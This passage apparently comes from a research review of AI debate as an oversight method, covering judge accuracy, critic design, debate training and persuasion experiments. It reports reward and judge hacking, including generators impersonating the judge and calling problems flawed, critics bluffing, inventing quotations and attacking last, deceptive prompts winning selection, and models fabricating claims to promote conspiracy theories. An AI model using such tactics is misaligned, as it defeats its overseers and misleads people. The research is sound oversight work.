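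Judges believed a lone consultant about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of the correct ones. Whether this improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model's choice is right, as with flips in a group discussion. When the model is right on 84% of questions, the judge has to gain more than five points on wrong answers for every point lost on correct ones. In Kenton and colleagues' data on shared material, debate and consultancy were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and consultancy was more accurate with weaker judges. Accuracy may be the wrong goal, though, if the verdicts will be used to train the model, because rewarding wrong answers reinforces them.

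A judge who knows that the model is usually right may also stop looking for errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-4 was right on 75% of them, and participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them were also given a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

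Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%, with a truth advantage of zero. People became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them, and more confident still after the research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took that as support. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions for its wrong answers would have led a layperson towards the correct one.

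Debate should help here, because an opponent can point out the contradiction that the participants failed to find. Recchia and colleagues tried a very simple version in a pilot with 192 people, who could chat with GPT-3.5 about each question. Those who also saw one argument for each answer scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The researchers didn't test debates with several rounds, and they knew of no published experiment in which any such method had helped human judges do better than they would with a frontier model that argued for its own answer.

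### A critic who may agree

In Kenton and colleagues' version, the opponent had to object even when the first answer was right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed that requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), so neither side has to defend something it judges to be false. A proposer writes a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, reads it and says whether it agrees and why. Both speak in two more rounds, and then a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution alone.

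The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added around 700 competition mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

The judges' score was macro-F1, because a judge who accepts nearly everything can look accurate when most solutions are correct. For a label such as "correct", F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of solutions given the label that deserve it and $R$ is the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 60.8% accurate, but its F1 is 75.6% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 37.8%.

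| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
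| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat the proposer's defence by 14 to 16 points in three of the original five pairings and made no difference in the other two. When the judge had a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 7 points. In the three successful pairings, judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions. Their acceptance rate for these was 7 to 10 points lower, and they did not reject noticeably more correct ones.

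In mathematics, comparing debate with the proposer's defence makes debate look more helpful than it is, because reading the defence made all three judges 7 to 11 points worse than seeing the solution alone. Debate only undid this damage for the gpt-oss judge, and the smallest Qwen judge still did worse than with the solution alone. Only the larger Qwen pair did better than with the solution alone.

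One commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate simply because debate makes judges say "correct" less often. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures, including Youden's J, which is the rate at which the judge accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. That is $p_T - p_F$, the truth advantage of the proposer. Their figures for balanced accuracy, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}J$, rose by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings on puzzles and code. The proposer's truth advantage therefore rose by 26 to 29 points, so the gains aren't an artefact of the scoring. (The comparison isn't quite a fair one between truth and falsehood, since a proposer's wrong solutions come mostly from harder problems.)

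### What makes a critique useful

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. Being better at solving the problems isn't enough. The smaller Qwen model solved 13 percentage points more of the coding problems than its judge and didn't help, while the larger one solved only 8.5 points more than its judge and did. Models also checked solutions better than they wrote them in every pairing, including the two where debate failed. In those two, the critic was little or no better than the judge at classifying solutions.

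The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge nearly always did. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after the proposer's defence but only 31% after a debate, and for the smallest Qwen judge the rate fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic took part, these judges tended to summarise the two positions and pick one.

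The first condition looks better supported than the second. Judges that benefited ended with a macro-F1 within 3 points of the critic's own, as would be expected if they had adopted the critic's opinion. In the later post, the larger Qwen judge's recall on code was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong, which also suggests that the judge followed the critic. Part of that drop is unavoidable because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". Evidently, a judge can write out its own derivation and still reach the conclusion the critic suggested.

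Rebuttals made little difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This would also be explained if verdicts depend on whether the critic agrees with the solution, because the first statement already shows that. One independent critique also takes less computation than a debate.

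Elasky and colleagues describe the rule as a hypothesis, and five pairings, or eight with mathematics, are too few to establish it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The puzzle experiments used only frontier models, which may have succeeded for other reasons. The critic and judge also always came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors.

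### Why hidden texts favour the truth more

When the text is hidden, a judge starts near 50% accuracy and the debaters have information it needs. In Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, debate helped three of the four judges, but all four did better still when they could read the text themselves. For the three it helped, debate recovered part of the accuracy lost by hiding the text. A judge that sees the same material as the debaters has no such loss to recover, and if it can answer most questions unaided, a persuasive false argument has more correct answers to overturn.

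The judge's work also differs. In Khan and colleagues' debates, software could confirm that a quotation was in the story, so the judge only had to work out what it meant. No such tool checks whether a step in a logic puzzle is valid. When Khan and colleagues' debates failed, the honest side had usually chosen its quotations badly, which a better debater could fix. In the failed logic debates, the honest side had often found the flaw but the judge couldn't recognise it, and more skilful debaters may not help much with that.

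Carro and colleagues' human judges fit this pattern better than they seem to. Nobody hid a text from them, but the debaters had facts about Concorde or nuclear fusion that many participants lacked, so the debates still gave participants new evidence. Those facts were probably in the model judges' training data. Carro and colleagues give much the same explanation for why the debates helped people but not most models.

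The gains on code and puzzles were large even though the judge lacked only skill, but they may not have come from the arguments. The critic in those experiments was free to agree, so its agreement or disagreement was useful information whatever it argued. When the experimenter assigns the sides, one debater always disagrees, so the judge learns nothing from the disagreement and has to rely on the arguments. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit in that setting. A direct test would keep Elasky and colleagues' problems and pairings but order the critic to attack every solution, right or wrong. Any remaining gain would have to come from the arguments.

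## Experiments that train models to win debates

Most of the debaters described so far had no training in debate. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, and training is a harder test. Khan and colleagues' best-of-N selection could only pick from arguments the model would have written anyway. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that were rewarded most. Over thousands of attempts, it can learn behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown.

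Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of problems correctly and earns 1 point whenever the judge accepts its answer. Its average reward is

$$a\,p_T + (1-a)\,p_F.$$

Getting more problems right raises the average reward at a rate of $p_T - p_F$, so the truth advantage is also the model's incentive to be right. With $a = 60\%$, $p_T = 90\%$ and $p_F = 20\%$, the average reward is 0.62, and solving every problem would raise it to 0.90. A trick that made the judge accept 95% of answers, whether right or wrong, would raise it to 0.95 even if the model solved no more problems than before. It would also reduce the truth advantage to zero, so solving more problems would no longer increase the reward.

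Models trained without an opponent tend to learn such tricks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, pairing them with judges that stayed the same throughout training. The judges accepted more and more solutions, but accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings. More accurate judges were harder to fool, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B can, with enough training, find ways to fool much stronger judges such as GPT-4.1.

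An opponent could point out the trick to the judge. But training also rewards the opponent for convincing the judge, so it may learn tricks too.

### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Training rewarded the argument for the answer the judge preferred and penalised the other argument by the same amount, while the judge learned from the answer key.

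On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, which widened the truth advantage from 46 points to 55. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%. The debaters also got better at winning, but this didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate, so the improvement seems to have come from training the judge. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models weren't capable enough yet. Accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, though less after the judge was trained.

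Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success training the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and their judge was GPT-4 Turbo. They first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts because it had agreed with even untrained consultants 72% of the time. On each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer at the end of the debate, whether or not that answer was correct.

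The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 points more accurate with the trained debaters, so training widened the truth advantage by 8 points. Similar training raised consultants' success rate from 36% to 50% but didn't make the judge more accurate. Since accuracy depends only on $p_T - p_F$, the consultants must have become about 14 points more persuasive when arguing for both true and false answers.

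The debaters learned to use more evidence, and the number of words they quoted nearly doubled. The consultants became repetitive, and by the end 98% of the quotations in their second speeches had already appeared in the first. Arnesen and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge, without any special training. Debaters from different stages of training had win rates under GPT-4o that correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuaded one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent discourages this, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one. Replies seem to have mattered little, since the judge was just as accurate when each side gave a single speech.

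In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared optimizing debaters to win with optimizing them to help the judge find the truth. They left the model unchanged and evolved the instructions it received, starting with 35 instructions in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the instructions competed in debates about QuALITY stories, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family, and a model wrote variations on the rest. In one version of the experiment, instructions survived by winning debates. In the other, they competed in pairs, and a pair did well if its debates led the judge to the correct answer.

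Accuracy usually drops between the questions used for selection and new ones. After 20 generations, instructions selected for persuasion had a smaller drop than those selected for truth in 83% of the conditions, by up to 13.94 points. This evidence for persuasion is weakened by the conditions that used only three or five questions, where selecting for truth can favour instructions that happened to work on those few. With 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model, the drop was 1.61 points smaller for instructions selected for truth. A smaller drop also doesn't imply better results on new questions, where selecting for persuasion often only matched selecting for truth.

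More persuasive instructions led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.892 for the smallest model. But Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept one family of instructions bad at persuading, and including it probably strengthens the correlation. In one of their runs, deception overtook rational argument as the most successful family in the last two generations. They advise against using persuasion as the only goal, because it can reward deceptive strategies.

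### A critic for mathematical solutions

Quotations are no help on a mathematics problem that everyone can see. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on such problems, which resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. (Kenton also led the 2024 study of nine tasks.) RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. One round of their debate works as follows:

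1. The generator reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A frozen judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is $1 - r$. If the generator wins six of eight, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
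5. Training adjusts the shared model using both rewards.

The rewards always add up to 1, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Neither side has an assigned answer. The generator can give a correct solution, and in most runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below the judge's score and quickly overtook it. Kenton and colleagues chose this setup to imitate a developer using an older model to supervise the training of its successor. They compared debate with a baseline in which the generator faced the judge without a critic, and with training in which the reward came from the answer key. In the debate and baseline conditions, they used the answer key only for measurement.

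To see whether the judge was still reliable, they calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth. MCC combines two differences. One is the generator's truth advantage, $p_T - p_F$. The other is $c_A - c_R$, where $c_A$ is the share of accepted solutions that are correct and $c_R$ is the share of rejected solutions that are correct. For a judge who does no worse than chance,

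$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{(p_T - p_F)(c_A - c_R)}.$$

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. If the generator learns to fool this judge, the judge might accept 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The judge is still right 72% of the time, but the generator's truth advantage has fallen from 70 points to 9, and the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.20.

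### Accuracy with and without the critic

The generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.74% with debate, 72.63% without a critic and 77.30% with rewards from the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy lost by relying on the weaker judge. The percentage is only a rough estimate, since the 77.30% comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

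The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because a developer with no answer key can't see the peak, and a method that has to be stopped there is hard to use. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Part of this stability could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate for debate that was four times lower, to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A baseline that learned as slowly might also have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

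Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a reviewer, to sound authoritative, and to dismiss problems as flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In late debates, the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't show the other hacking behaviours.

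Such tricks seem to spread easily from one problem to the next. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems. The model did much better on its training problems than on new ones when its rewards came from the answer key. The difference was much smaller when the judge provided the rewards, although accuracy on new problems still suffered. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar from problem to problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it then uses everywhere.

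Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline. Requiring the generator to write short numbered steps also made the hacking worse.

### Critics that mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues' results depended on limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for long texts, and won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Word limits are a crude solution, because a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, and the critic still occasionally dominated the game at that length.

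Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. A critic told to confirm correct solutions and a critic told to attack came to behave the same way, because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some critiques identified steps the generator had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also describe superficial attempts to convince the judge with capital letters and emphatic language.

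They argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle, because the developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Such a critic is useful if it forces the generator to write solutions that survive its attacks. However, they admit that the critics in their experiment fell short of this ideal.

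Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, observed much more serious hacking with a similar design. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The debate ended after the critique in one version, while in another the proposer replied and the critic then responded a final time.

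With the weaker judge, both versions produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training with rewards from the answer key. In the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive terms. It sometimes agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the proposal in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it also rejected more correct proposals over time, but the change was slower and smaller.

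The reward formula allowed the proposer to keep improving while the judge got worse. If the critic lowers the acceptance rate for correct proposals from 90% to 30%, and the rate for wrong ones from 20% to 5%, the judge rejects most correct proposals, but being right still raises the proposer's chance of success by 25 percentage points. If the critic wins every time, both rates are zero and the proposer no longer gains anything by being right. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

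Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a proposal, gets no reward for honesty, and speaks last. They expect the same problem with other models and tasks. Possible remedies include penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether such fixes would keep working or whether subtler failures would replace this one.

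Kenton and colleagues point instead to differences between the two experiments. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (somewhat under 600 words). The Gemini model, by contrast, could still improve a lot at both solving and criticising.

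This might explain some of the rise in the Qwen model's accuracy, which could partly reflect learning to fit its reasoning into the limit. It explains the critic's behaviour less convincingly. Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the game when they let it write at length, as the diagnosis by Wells and colleagues would predict. Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words, while the Qwen critics could write several times as much, and this difference may matter more than how much the models still had to learn. Applying the word limits to the Qwen models could test this.

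Wells and colleagues' results are also preliminary. They used only one random seed and one dataset for the comparison, and spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline.

### Finding an error and convincing the judge

In the experiments so far, the critic was not rewarded for being right. Kenton and colleagues also froze the generator and used the answer key to train critics in two ways. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly itself, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded the other when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

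The model could therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution, but it had trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too stubborn, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. In the 2024 study of nine tasks, judges also ruled against debaters who had correctly identified a logical error.

A weaker judge can benefit more from further argument. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were more reliable with a critique than without one, and more reliable still when the generator could reply, although adding a reply had made no difference with the standard judge. With the reply, the generator became almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

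The arguments were often poor. The critic bluffed and made up quotations, and the generator answered with accusations and emphatic formatting. Yet the judge focused more on mathematical details with the generator's reply than without it. Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their models, had found that rebuttals barely changed the verdict. Rebuttals may become more useful once a critic has learned to bluff, because the generator can then expose false objections.

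In another test, the generator was instructed to give a wrong answer. It obeyed at first, but soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with normal instructions. This suggests that on these problems, being right is an easier way to win than defending an error. The same thing happened without a critic, so the result doesn't show that debate makes the difference. The test is also mild, since an instruction is easier to overcome than a habit learned in training. A critic told to mislead the weak judge kept inventing errors throughout training, though the generator still improved.

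Researchers disagree on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a frozen critic worked no better than a baseline with no critic, and they concluded that both players have to learn together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic as well as the proposer. They used best-of-N selection in place of training and tested debates on programming, puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open models as judges. Where the proposer learned to exploit the judge, more rounds of debate reduced the exploitation.

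The choice of method could explain the disagreement. A proposer that only selects among its usual answers is unlikely to find an unusual trick, so a fixed critic may be good enough, but a proposer trained for a long time could learn what the fixed critic overlooks. Wells and colleagues hadn't yet tested a fixed critic, which they consider an important missing comparison.

### Training a prover and an estimator

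Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether training could produce the good estimator that their prover-estimator protocol needs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both players on QuALITY questions. The prover broke the claim that a given answer was correct into parts, and the estimator assigned a probability to each part. A stronger commercial model replaced the human as the final judge.

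In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' game, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts, with a penalty of $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is the estimated probability and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always outputs 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. They rewarded the prover for finding claims on which the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

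Neither player learned much. The estimator's penalties fluctuated without consistently improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In one transcript, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator put all its probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. Guan and Hou started with a 1-billion-parameter model, and versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

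Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically produce strategies that models can learn, and that the small size of the models isn't the only reason. The first conclusion is reasonable, but their data can't establish the second. They tracked how far the prover moved from its original behaviour during training, and it barely moved, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a prover would do if it did respond to the incentives. They also kept the debates shallow and didn't test arguments with hidden errors, the problem that the protocol is meant to solve.

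Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days, which shows that a better test would need a lot of computing time. Guan and Hou propose starting with claims that software can check, and training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable. The prover would start learning to exploit the estimator's mistakes only after that.

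## Tests of whether models argue better for truth or for what they believe

A language model that argues for the true answer is usually also arguing for the answer it would give if asked directly. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments with model persuaders, the true answer always matched the model's neutral answer, so the models may have argued better for the truth only because they already favoured it. Most debate experiments have the same problem. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so a debater rarely had to defend a true answer that it would have rejected.

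A model's "belief" here is just the answer it gives consistently when nobody has assigned it a side. Suppose that arguing for the truth raises a persuader's success rate by $\tau$ points, arguing for its belief raises it by $\beta$ points, and the two effects add up. If the persuader's own answers are right on a share $k$ of two-choice questions, then

$$p_T - p_F = \tau + (2k - 1)\beta.$$

If a persuader is right on 90% of questions ($k = 90\%$) and does 20 points better when arguing for what it believes, it will do 16 points better when arguing for the true answer, even if truth has no effect of its own. On questions where the same persuader is right half the time, this advantage is zero. Where it is right only 30% of the time, it does 8 points better arguing for the false answer. Training could also remove the advantage by teaching the model to argue as well against its beliefs as for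 them.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, gives reasons to expect that truth itself could help or hinder a persuader. True explanations are consistent, while people who defend a false position may have to explain away contradictions. But true claims also have to fit the world, whereas a misleading argument can take whatever form suits the persuader.

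### Moral dilemmas without an answer key

One way to study belief separately from truth is to use questions with no correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 of these, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it.

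The researchers asked each of four models every question five times, required a clear position, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145 questions. They call this method relatively weak because a model can give the same answer every time without holding anything we would call a belief.

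Asking a model to choose a side would have been a worse method, because the choice can depend on who is judging. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's belief, all four models often chose to defend the judge's presumed view over their own. They rarely chose to argue against their own belief when they had no description of the judge.

In the debates, each side had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, decided who won. The researchers told the judge to be objective and gave it no personality. Each pair of models argued both sides of every question. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest debater, winning 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4.

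These win rates average over both sides. When the researchers rated each model separately for arguing for and against its belief, all four had higher ratings when arguing for it. The gap depended on the format. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse arguing against its belief when both debaters wrote at the same time, but only a little worse when they took turns. Consultants also won more often when they argued for what they believed.

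The judge's own beliefs could also explain this apparent evidence for $\beta$. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. A judge that shares most of a debater's views can create an apparent belief advantage, just as one that already knows the answers can create an apparent truth advantage.

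The models probably shared views on questions such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, or whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the debate judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, and suggest measuring them in future work.

### Better arguments for the side the model rejects

Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written about the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which was which. For all four debaters, it rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

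Studies of people have found that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate stories. The researchers suggest this as an explanation but doubt that it applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that the less popular side needs more argument. For example, it takes only a sentence to say that a judge should refuse a bribe, but defending the decision to take it requires a longer case.

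If the arguments for a model's belief were no better than those against it, it becomes more likely that they won because the judge already agreed with the conclusion. The ratings can't prove this, because one model made them by comparing single arguments outside their debates. But they suggest a risk in training models on ratings of argument quality, since a rater who rewards clarity and evidence may reward arguments for conclusions the model rejects.

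### Conspiracy theories and human targets

Experiments with human targets avoid part of this problem. Two language models may share a belief because they learned from similar data, but a researcher can choose people who haven't made up their minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, discussed the theory with a model that argued for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

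The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the model argued for.

| Persuader | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

Without the instruction to use only true claims, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when arguing for the true side and the false side. The 95% confidence intervals are consistent with an advantage for the true side of at most 1 point with the modified model and 3.6 points with the standard one. The other three models differed in which side did better.

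GPT-4o would probably have rejected most of these theories if asked neutrally, so truth and belief should both have helped it argue against them. The results suggest that neither helped much when the target was unsure and the model could make things up. Removing the safeguards made no significant difference, so GPT-4o's usual training didn't limit its case for the theories. The two sides didn't have equal evidence, though, as 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's checkable claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one.

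When the modified GPT-4o argued for the true side, it also produced more large changes in belief and fewer small ones, which the averages don't show. It moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for the truth also had a larger effect when Costello and colleagues asked participants what they would post online. After a model argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, while no model that argued for a theory raised that share by more than 9 points.

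### Telling the model to use only true claims

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by nearly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged. Milgrom's theory would lead us to expect this, because a salesman who can hide facts but not invent them has fewer favorable facts to present when the product is bad.

Part of the drop came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against it once it had begun to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. The remaining conversations must therefore have raised belief by about 7.8 points on average, since

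$$0.852 \times 7.8 + 0.148 \times (-14.4) \approx 4.5.$$

About 4 points of the 7-point drop from 11.9 came from weaker persuasion, and about 3 came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions.

The model could still mislead people with true statements, because it picked suggestive facts and left out context. Even without the instruction, most of its claims for the theories were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favour of a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points.

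GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had received the instruction, although the researchers had explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. When assigned to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Counted by assigned side, this is a very large advantage for truth, but it arose because the model usually declined to argue for the false side, so it doesn't measure how persuasive that side would have been.

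### Targets who already know something

Most of Costello and colleagues' participants started near the middle of the scale. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that where people start matters a great deal. Across the four experiments, models persuaded people to switch to the true answer 81% of the time and to the false answer 71% of the time. These figures cover only the 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the participant couldn't tell from its track record whether it was right.

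The advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. According to the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage grew because confidence protected correct answers more than wrong ones. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of talking someone out of a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

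However, people who were right could still be swayed by a bare assertion. In one experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons. This changed their minds 25% of the time when the claim was true and 32% when it was false. Truth had an advantage only when people could talk to the model, perhaps because a conversation gives a knowledgeable person a chance to expose a weak argument.

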